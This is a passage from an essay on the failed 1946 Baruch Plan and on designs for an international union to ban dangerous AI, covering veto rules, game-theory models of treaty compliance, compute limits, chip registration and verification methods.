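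Baruch also wanted to remove the veto, but only on atomic energy. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he said. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members objects, so any of them could have blocked sanctions against itself.

Neither Acheson nor Lilienthal accepted these additions. There was a good case against the veto clause. Sanctions serious enough to stop a great power would probably mean war, and governments willing to fight one would not be deterred by a Security Council veto. The Commission later acknowledged that a grave violation might give other states the right to defend themselves, which the Charter lets them do without the Council's approval. So the clause added little to what they could already do, and it gave the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse the plan. But it is hard to ask a country to give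 up its bombs under a treaty that lets the most likely violators veto their own punishment. More recent proposals for an international AI body face the same problem when they set voting rules.

### Controls first or disarmament first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month, the parties would destroy their bombs within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely.

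The Soviet proposal provided only weak enforcement. Gromyko wanted each government to punish violators within its own borders, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans on weapons and methods of war that had failed, including one on poisoning wells. In July Gromyko said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union would have kept its veto there. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he thought only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, so the Americans were greatly exaggerating the importance of inspection.

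The two plans put the same steps in opposite orders. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once an adequate control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to accept a survey of its uranium and give up control of its mines while the Americans still had their bombs. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946) gave Moscow the text of Baruch's December proposals, under which the Commission, most of whose twelve members were friendly to Washington, would decide when each stage was complete. The consultants had also assured American readers, in aText Soviet officials could read, that their country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed midway, because the atomic plants would still be there.

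The Soviet order would have exposed the Americans instead. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, they were demobilising quickly and regarded the bomb as their answer to the Soviet army in Europe. They would have had to destroy their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. Under either order, the loss would have been hard to reverse, because dismantled bombs take time to replace and a government cannot make foreign inspectors forget where its mines and factories are.

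A standard solution is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side risks much at once. Baruch proposed stages, but the United States would give up all its bombs only in the last one. In October 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that a ban on weapons and a treaty on control take effect at the same time. By then the Americans did not trust the Soviet version of control, which left each country in charge of its own mines and plants.

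### The votes and the end of the talks

The Soviet position did soften somewhat. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned in October 1946 that his government appeared to oppose verification altogether. Cables from Stalin's files show that Stalin approved a proposal in November by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Gromyko then accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but still insisted on the veto over sanctions.

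Baruch forced a decision before the Commission's membership changed at the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission adopted a report based on his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

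The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, and talks continued for another year with little hope of agreement. The agenda of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) included the Commission's third report, in which the Commission announced that the talks had reached an impasse. The United States wanted to suspend the Commission's work, and the Ukrainian delegate told the Council that this was meant to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on eliminating atomic weapons. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American resolution endorsing the Commission's proposals. The Commission stopped work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test. The world had no general treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, and that treaty let five countries keep theirs.

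### Rival explanations of the failure

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. This is the strongest evidence that no American offer could have succeeded, but Gromyko was speaking forty years afterwards, and a government may build a weapon as insurance while it negotiates. The Americans did much the same, testing two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946 while the Commission was discussing how to abolish atomic weapons.

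Espionage made agreement less likely. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the Soviet Union had less need of the knowledge that the Americans were offering to share in stages. Its programme's greatest weakness was a lack of uranium, and the Authority's first task would have been to take control of the world's uranium. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946, also made it harder for American politicians to defend sharing anything.

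The United States insisted on keeping its bombs during the transition. This was an obstacle, but it is difficult to imagine a president doing otherwise. The arsenal held only about nine bombs in mid-1946, and its size was secret. A firm date for destroying it would have tested Soviet intentions better than Baruch's open-ended promise did, but the Senate might not have accepted one.

Stalin also had reasons to fear inspection that had nothing to do with cheating. Surveyors and foreign engineers would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country, could have located targets for American bombers, and might have come across labour camps. International ownership would have been still more intrusive, because the Authority would have run mines and power plants inside a state that tried to plan its whole economy. The consultants had proposed such ownership partly to reduce the need for inspectors,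 but the Soviet government would still have had to admit foreigners to run these facilities.

The US and Soviet governments disagreed about more than the veto, which got the most attention and which Kihss described as the only major point of divergence. If Baruch had dropped the veto clause, they would still have disagreed about when the United States would give up its bombs and who would own the mines. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and find that the US administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946. Removing any one of these obstacles would probably not have saved the plan, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

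A union formed by rivals after a war nobody won would face most of the same obstacles. It would have a better chance if the rivals agreed on the order of steps before either had a large lead, because in 1946 every possible order favoured one side.

### The movement for world government

Many of the scientists who supported the plan thought it did not go far enough. Albert Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, founded in May 1946 to raise money for public education about the bomb. The committee held that other nations could work out how to build the bomb, that no military defence against it was possible, and that the only solution was international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war. When the negotiations stalled, Einstein and his colleagues concluded that this solution required a world government.

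In an open letter to the UN General Assembly in October 1947, Einstein proposed giving the Assembly authority over the Security Council and having citizens elect the Assembly's delegates directly. He argued that if the Soviet Union refused to take part, the other countries should form a partial world government and keep membership open to the Soviets. He thought such a government would have to include most of the world's industry to be effective, and that it must not become an alliance against the countries outside it. Four leading Soviet scientists replied that world government was a cover for American domination.

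World federation was briefly a respectable idea in American politics. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, had tens of thousands of members, and in 1949 more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution to make world federation a goal of US policy, but it never passed. Support collapsed after the Korean War began in 1950, and Einstein's committee dissolved in 1951.

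### Russell and the case for coercion

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell shared Einstein's goal but was prepared to support threatening war to achieve it. In articles from 1945 and 1946, he argued that the United States and its allies should form an international government and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviets to give in, but believed that if they refused, war would come eventually anyway and would be far worse once both sides had atomic bombs. In his autobiography, he recalled suggesting in 1948 that the remedy might be "the threat of immediate war by the United States" to force nuclear disarmament on the Soviet Union.

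The argument depended on the American atomic monopoly, which ended in August 1949. In a 1951 essay in *The Atlantic* on the future of mankind, Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would unite the world and monopolise all the major weapons. This government might result from an American or a Soviet victory or, in theory, from universal agreement. The most hopeful route he considered at all probable was an alliance of countries that wanted an international government and eventually became too strong for the Soviet Union to stay out. This closely resembles a union that starts with willing members and presses outsiders to join.

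None of Russell's three outcomes had occurred by 2000. He had underestimated how much mutual fear of retaliation would restrain both governments, and he did not foresee that they would agree in 1972 to limit missile defences. That none occurred is strong evidence against his near-certainty, but much weaker evidence that the risk was small, because a world with an even chance of nuclear war would also have avoided one half the time.

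His case for threatening war rested on a comparison of expected deaths, which can be written as

q × W₁ < s × p × W₂

Here q is the chance that the threat leads to war now, and W₁ is the number of deaths in that war; p is the chance of a later war if nobody acts, W₂ is the number of deaths in it, and s is the chance that a coerced union would prevent it. With invented values of 30% for q, 10 million for W₁ and 200 million for W₂, the threat causes 3 million expected deaths. If p is 90% and s is 80%, it prevents 144 million, and with the same s but a p of 10%, it still prevents 16 million. But if p is 10% and s is only 5%, it prevents 1 million and does more harm than good. Russell's critics could therefore attack his certainty about a later war or his confidence that a forced union would last.

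The second was especially doubtful. Controls on defeated Germany and Iraq lasted less than a decade, and the Soviet Union was a victor with the largest army in Europe. A government that joined under threat would have good reason to prepare secretly for when the threat weakened. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a related objection in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that force can keep order only in a society that already has some sense of community, and that a constitution cannot create that sense.

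The threat might also have failed. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could meanwhile have occupied much of western Europe. If Stalin had understood this, he might well have refused the ultimatum, and the United States would have had to start a war or admit that it had been bluffing.

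There were moral objections too. A preventive war would certainly kill people in order to prevent deaths that were only predicted, and any country with a temporary military lead could use the same reasoning to justify an attack. A world government founded on conquest would have no rival to restrain it, and its subjects would have nowhere to escape to. Russell accepted that an American-led world government might be harsh, but thought it preferable to a Soviet one or to another world war. The US government did not adopt his view, and when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, the administration disowned the speech.

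Russell turned to campaigning for disarmament in the 1950s, after both sides had developed hydrogen bombs. The western countries built a strong alliance, NATO, but it was a defence pact rather than a government. The Soviet Union responded in 1955 by forming the Warsaw Pact.

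## Who decides: designs for the union

Baruch wanted to abolish the veto on atomic energy matters because a country accused of making bombs could have used it to block its own punishment. A union that banned dangerous AI would face the same problem, and it would also have to act quickly, because a large training run may take only about ninety days. Before the forbidden system was ready, the union would have to establish that a member had broken the rules and then send inspectors or soldiers.

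Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed several designs that could serve such a union. They differ most in what happens when members disagree.

| Design | Who sits | Who declares a breach | Who can block action | Who carries it out | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World federal state | An elected assembly and executive | Federal courts | No single country | Federal police and troops | Days, if the offender has no army |
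| UN agency | A board of member states, with the Security Council above it | The board | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Member states | Months or years |
| Great-power council | The United States and China at first | Both together | Either of them | Each government | Five days for a reply, then as long as the two take to agree |
| Central computing body | The founding states | Each state for itself | Nobody, unless the host country defends the site | Any state able to disable the computers | Hours or days |
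| Treaty of like-minded states | Every state that joins | Nobody in particular | Any permanent member, once a case reaches the Security Council | Each government at home | Fast at home, no deadline abroad |

### A federation with its own forces

The most detailed plan for a world federal state is probably *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), in which two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, proposed turning the United Nations into a limited world government. All countries would disarm. An assembly weighted roughly by population would elect an executive council of seventeen, with no national vetoes. The council would control a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 professional soldiers.

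Clark and Sohn were mainly concerned with war and nuclear weapons, but a federation would also have an advantage in enforcing an AI ban. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787, in defense of the American constitution, that a government that can give orders only to states has to fight them when they disobey, whereas one that can give orders to individuals can take them to court. A federal union could arrest the director of a forbidden laboratory without accusing her country of wrongdoing.

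This works as long as the offenders are individuals or companies. If the government of a large country protects the laboratory, the federal police will need an army behind them, and the federation will again be fighting a state. Clark and Sohn would have prevented this by disarming every country first. But the great powers would then have to give up their weapons before they had much evidence that the federation would protect them, and disagreement over a similar order of steps helped to defeat the 1946 plan.

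### A UN agency

*Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposes a much weaker body, an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, would offer governments access to beneficial AI if they renounced weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and any system that posed a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. He does not propose an immediate halt to research. Governments would instead periodically review progress towards general AI and consider whether they needed further limits, so a union that adopted his design would have to add the ban.

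The IAEA holds a conference of all its members every year, but a board of 35 states supervises its work. The board meets five times a year, appoints the agency's head and judges whether members are complying. It decides most matters by majority, and no state has a veto. Chesterman would use this structure for an AI agency and give industry, academics and activists some part in it. The AI agency would also collect information about rogue systems and take reports of emergencies, although he doubts that governments would always report promptly. The Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and a government might be even less willing to report an escaped AI that nobody could trace to it.

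The IAEA has about 2,500 staff but cannot punish violators itself. It relies on its members to do that and, in extreme cases, has relied on the Security Council. Chesterman accepts that an AI agency would have the same weakness, because stricter laws and stronger institutions attract fewer participants. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes supplementing a similar agency with a separate non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips. Members could then perhaps deny chips to a violator without asking the Security Council.

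The nuclear version of this process has been slow. The IAEA board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. A developer could have completed five consecutive ninety-day training runs in those fifteen months.

Some people think aviation would be a better model. [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* points out that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas AI, like air travel, is already part of ordinary life. The International Civil Aviation Organization grew out of a conference in Chicago in 1944, during the Second World War. Under its founding convention, a member of its council may not vote in a dispute to which it is a party, and if an airline defies a ruling, other countries must close their airspace to it. But airlines depend on foreign airports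 every day, while a secret AI project may need foreign suppliers only until it has enough chips.

A UN agency would also have to wait for governments to agree on what to forbid. The declaration that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026 now has more than thirty backers, according to [Re]Group Playbook. But at the same General Assembly, Türkiye proposed a UN convention, Singapore a looser framework convention, and Britain a set of global principles. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* notes sharp disagreement among governments, particularly between rich and developing countries, about which risks matter. The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013, but efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them recently suffered another setback.

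### A council of great powers

In November 2025, MIRI published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore puts these two countries, the most able to build superintelligence, in charge and has them bring in or restrain everyone else.

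They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would set policy, approve the budget and authorise challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. All its proactive decisions would need consensus. Other members of the union would accept the same ban but have no vote on the council, although it could invite some of them to its discussions. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the union can change its rules quickly.

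Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the technical limits. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years and can recall them. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General can change the main limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

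The draft also makes breaches easier to define. If a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the union assumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove intent. The "red light" in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report worked the same way.

Disagreement between the United States and China makes licensing stricter but enforcement weaker. Training runs large enough to need monitoring require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so if either refuses, the run does not start. But if the two countries disagree about punishing a violation, the council does nothing.

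It also assumes that each government has experts who can judge the other's models. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports India Narrative's assessment that Washington still depends on AI companies to tell it how safe their systems are. If American inspectors could not evaluate models at home, they would be little help in checking models in a Chinese data centre.

Smaller countries might reasonably object to obeying rules that two governments can rewrite. *Article III* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty instead has a conference of all members elect the executive council and consider compliance cases. This is fairer and would let a majority condemn a great power over its objections, but the majority would still need a way to make that power comply. Taiwan is a harder case because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and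 colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement on AI would be difficult to negotiate if the war had been about Taiwan.

### Concentrating the computers

A design called multi-sovereign deterrence would put much of the world's AI computing capacity under one international institution, and several governments would keep the power to intervene if it became dangerous. The design builds on "mutual assured AI malfunction", a 2025 idea from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which rival states deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects.

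Under this design, any one capable state could stop the computers without permission, whereas on the Security Council one permanent member can block enforcement. This makes the response very fast but allows mistakes and blackmail. Suppose five states can each disable the computers, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of doing so for a bad reason. The chance of at least one unjustified shutdown is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% a year. A union that feared extinction might accept this risk, but hospitals and businesses that relied on the computers would be unhappy with it.

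The design would work best against misuse of the central facility. The switch on that facility would not shut down a second one that a country built in secret, so the union would still have to find the hidden site and decide who should act. The country hosting the central facility could also seize it, as the consultants of 1946 feared a government might seize an atomic plant.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a project that would also concentrate authority, but in order to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The project would have a monopoly on AGI, and its structure would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A union that banned AGI would reject this purpose, but it could still learn from Forethought's preferred model, Intelsat, an international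 organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites.

### A treaty of like-minded states

Some governments may not want to wait for the great powers. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes a treaty that any state could join. Its members would ban AI above a limit on computing power, ban human-level AI altogether, and declare the locations of their large stocks of AI hardware. They would review the limits every year in Geneva. Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture when he wrote the draft and has since become a prominent campaigner for a ban. In a 2026 article for Persuasion, he argues that testing models before release and controlling exports fall far short of what is needed.

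The treaty could work fastest against offenders in countries that had joined and meant to comply, because each government would have to prepare and regularly test a plan for halting a dangerous training run on its own territory. The treaty is much weaker between governments. Members would report suspected offenders to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an international agency, and until they had created one, nobody would be responsible for ruling that a member had cheated.

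States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 and it came into force in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined. A compute treaty would have the same difficulty if the United States and China stayed out, although its members might have more economic influence. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This could influence companies that want foreign customers, but a military programme has no such customers to lose.

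### When the suspect has a veto

Suppose a permanent member of the Security Council is secretly training a banned model, and another government's satellites have detected heat from an undeclared data centre.

If the union were a UN agency like Chesterman's, its inspectors would ask to visit and the suspect would presumably refuse. The board could then declare a breach by majority vote, even if the suspect objected. But sanctions or force would need a Security Council resolution, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a suspect with a permanent seat could veto any binding measure.

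Permanent members have used the veto in their own cases. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with an International Court of Justice judgment in Nicaragua's favor. Permanent members have also used the veto to protect allies. In 2017, after a UN investigation concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, Syria's ally Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

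The General Assembly could meet within days and condemn the suspect, but it can only recommend action. In March 2022, after Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, 141 countries voted in the Assembly to demand that it withdraw, but Russia continued the war. Governments could still cite the agency's finding when they imposed their own sanctions. After Russia shut down the Syrian investigation, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to let that treaty's own inspectors identify those responsible for attacks. Russia could not veto that decision, but it could still veto any punishment by the Security Council.

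Suppose the union has adopted the MIRI draft and the United States suspects China. (The argument would be the same with the countries reversed.) According to MIRI's *Summary*, China would have five days to answer an American inquiry. If it denied everything, the United States could request a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council would have to approve. The article on the council's voting rules requires consensus, with no exception for a member under suspicion. Taken on its own, that article would let China block both the inspection and a finding against itself. The official process could therefore stop even earlier than at the UN, before any neutral inspector had visited the site. The council's only two members would be the accuser and the accused, though MIRI suggests that it could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes.

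The United States would still have some options. It could withhold approval from every Chinese training run that needed monitoring, which would be expensive for Chinese companies. It could also act on its own intelligence, because the draft lets members respond to credible evidence, with force as a last resort, and has the council review any use of force. The main restraint on a cheating great power is therefore the other great power. That may be realistic, but it would not help much if both cheated, and a smaller member that discovered the breach would have to persuade one of them to act.

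In a council of two, taking away the suspect's vote would leave the accuser to decide alone. The League of Nations had a similar voting rule and used it to expel the Soviet Union in December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet invasion of Finland. The Soviet Union kept fighting and annexed part of Finland the following March.

A larger council would at least give the suspect a fairer hearing. In a council of five, for example, four members would vote on the case of the fifth. Suppose each voter independently has a 90% chance of being convinced of the suspect's guilt if it is guilty and a 20% chance if it is innocent.

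| Votes needed for action | Chance of acting against a guilty member | Chance of acting against an innocent member |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 66% | 0.2% |
| Three of the four | 95% | 2.7% |

The figures are invented, but a real union would face the same choice. If it believed one undetected project could kill everyone, it would probably prefer to require three votes. If it thought a mistaken attack on a nuclear power was the greater danger, it would want all four. In practice the votes would not be independent, because the members might all rely on the same faulty intelligence and allies tend to vote together. For example, the European Union can suspend a member's rights only after all the others agree that it has seriously breached the union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland each promised to block action against the other.

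### Which design suits which ending

If one country had defeated all its rivals, it could impose almost any of these designs. As the only great power left, it would also be the member most able to break the ban, and the others could do little about it. A federation that could overrule the victor would solve this, but I doubt many victors would agree to one. Intelsat's original voting rules are a possible compromise. The American company COMSAT started with 61% of the votes, and important decisions needed that share plus at least 12.5% more, so the United States could block these decisions alone but needed partners to pass them. A victor might accept terms like these, which resemble Ikenberry's "strategic restraint", while its partners still had something to offer.

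A victorious coalition would find a UN agency more natural, since a victorious coalition designed the Security Council. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the voting rules at Yalta in February 1945, and the Soviet Union cast the first veto a year later. The Council can still act against defeated or isolated countries when its permanent members agree, as it did against Iraq in 1990 and 1991. But a permanent member that lost the next war would keep its seat and its veto, because amendments to the Charter need every permanent member's approval. The victors might therefore have to found a new organisation, as the Allies did in 1945, and they would be wise to agree in advance on how to treat one of their own suspected of breaking the ban.

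Two rival powers that survived the war would be unlikely to let anyone outvote them. They already have satellites and spies to watch each other, so a council of great powers would suit them best. Each would still need a reason to keep its word. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, provided it is mutual.

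A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth G to a country, that a catastrophe would cost it L, and that p is the chance that building the system causes one. If the other side is obeying the ban, cheating pays when

(1 − p) × G > p × L

or, put another way, when p is less than G / (G + L). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government should obey when it thinks the risk is above 10% and cheat when it thinks the risk is lower. The estimate of risk therefore matters as much as the treaty.

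A country has less reason to obey the ban if its rival is cheating. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1, a tie 0 and a catastrophe −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if one country builds dangerous AI and 25% if both do. If its rival builds, a country can expect −2.6 by obeying and −2.25 by building too. If its rival obeys, it can expect 0 by obeying and −1 by building. On these figures, a country should obey if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that its rival will. If it thought the risk of catastrophe was lower, it would need more confidence that its rival would obey. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that states can constrain AI development and deployment in ways they can verify, report and have independently audited. Without constraints of this kind, the first article's case for mutual restraint would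 be much weaker.

Opponents of arms control are likely to put a higher value on winning. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. If the benefit of winning were as large as the harm of a catastrophe, a state could expect to gain by cheating on a compliant rival whenever the risk of catastrophe was below 50%. A war might convince governments either that uncontrolled AI is terrifying or that they had nearly lost for lack of it.

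Countries that stayed neutral would have little say in a bargain between the survivors. Whichever way the war ended, they could still sign a treaty among themselves and have working rules and trained inspectors ready if the great powers later wanted to join.

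## What is banned and how breaches are detected

To judge a suspected breach, a union's council needs a rule that inspectors can check. Scher and colleagues limit the amount of computation in a training run because a developer can estimate it beforehand. Banning dangerous abilities directly would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Limits on training

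The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must notify the union in advance, give its technical staff supervised access to the code and data, and use only methods from an approved list. Anyone may carry out smaller runs without permission. The technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars.

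Existing models need a separate rule. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The union could not get the downloaded copies back, so the draft lets people keep using these models but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are low. The trillion-parameter model in the opening example would need 120 times the permitted computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount. An opponent could object that people have used models of this size for some time without a catastrophe, so the union would be giving up useful systems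 for an uncertain gain.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size would need almost four months to reach a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but little more than a day to reach 10²⁴.

### Finding and registering the chips

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the time in seconds that n chips need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is

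t = 10²⁴ / (n × 10¹⁵)

At the assumed speed, 16 chips need about two years and 1,000 chips need about 12 days. That speed is optimistic because it requires the chips to use a less precise number format, which doubles an H100's maximum speed, and to reach half of that maximum. At the speeds more usual in training, each run would take about two and a half times as long.

The draft requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared site that the union can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by a fast connection or work together on a task, so a company cannot evade the rule by splitting its chips between two rooms. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely for permitted work.

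Each member has 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, number and connections of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Nobody may destroy chips, even broken ones, without supervision. Supervision would prevent disputes like the one over the weapons Iraq destroyed in secret.

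An appendix to the draft sets out a faster timetable for large clusters and a slower one for small ones.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the union should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
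| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The union would register each cluster at about the time the cluster could finish a forbidden run, except for the very largest clusters, which are the hardest to hide. The two years allowed for the smallest clusters do not fit well with the treaty text's 120-day deadline, which covers clusters of every size above 16. Scher and colleagues expect that finding 10,000 chips would be fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. To find the smaller clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory declarations and interviews with the technicians who install them.

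### Checking what registered chips are doing

A data centre that runs existing models for the public uses the same chips as one that trains a forbidden model. Inspectors could count the chips and install sealed cameras to make sure none leave. To find out what the chips are doing, they could measure power use and network traffic, or ask the operator for a list of every task and rerun a sample.

They could also slow the connections between chips. Training depends on fast connections, while a chip answering a user's question only has to send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models but could not efficiently train one together. But at the speed assumed above,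 one group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days, so the union would need smaller groups or additional checks.

Inspectors can also account for the time each chip spends working. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a month, so if inspectors can confirm how it used more than about 96% of them, too few are left for a forbidden run. With 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm more than 99.6%. The largest data centres are the easiest to find, but they need the most exact accounts. If the union cannot get enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

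Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspections could begin as soon as inspectors have access to the sites, but that most of the methods they examine need years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined government. States could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

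The most ambitious technical proposal is for hardware-enabled guarantees. A small extra processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, would report what the chip does or prevent it from doing certain things. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of this technology, doubt that existing commercial security would be good enough, partly because chip companies hurry their products to market. A government might also suspect that a rival had hidden a weakness in the design. To guard against this, two hostile blocs could each make their own processor and have the device lock if the processors' outputs differed.

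Aarne and Petrie would also have experts take apart a random sample of finished devices. Examining one in every thousand would give a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a compromised batch of a thousand. But this would not help against a country that keeps a stockpile of older chips without the extra processor. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues consider two to five years more realistic for secure features built into the chips themselves.

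Research published in 2026 has narrowed some of these problems but has not yet given inspectors a complete system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks twenty mechanisms by feasibility and places the ones a treaty would most need, including meters that count a chip's operations and remote off-switches, in the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers how to identify all the data entering and leaving a cluster when the two sides have no processor they both trust, but not how to decide whether the work itself was legal. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) states that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

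David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of a possible deal with China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He has a good case if American inspectors have to stay outside China, since satellites cannot show what a chip is calculating. If China let inspectors into its large data centres, they could at least count the chips and confirm which ones were off without relying on trust or new technology, but they would not know whether China had a smaller data centre elsewhere.

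### Research and the people who do it

The draft restricts research on more capable general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Scientists could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as finding drugs or studying the climate.

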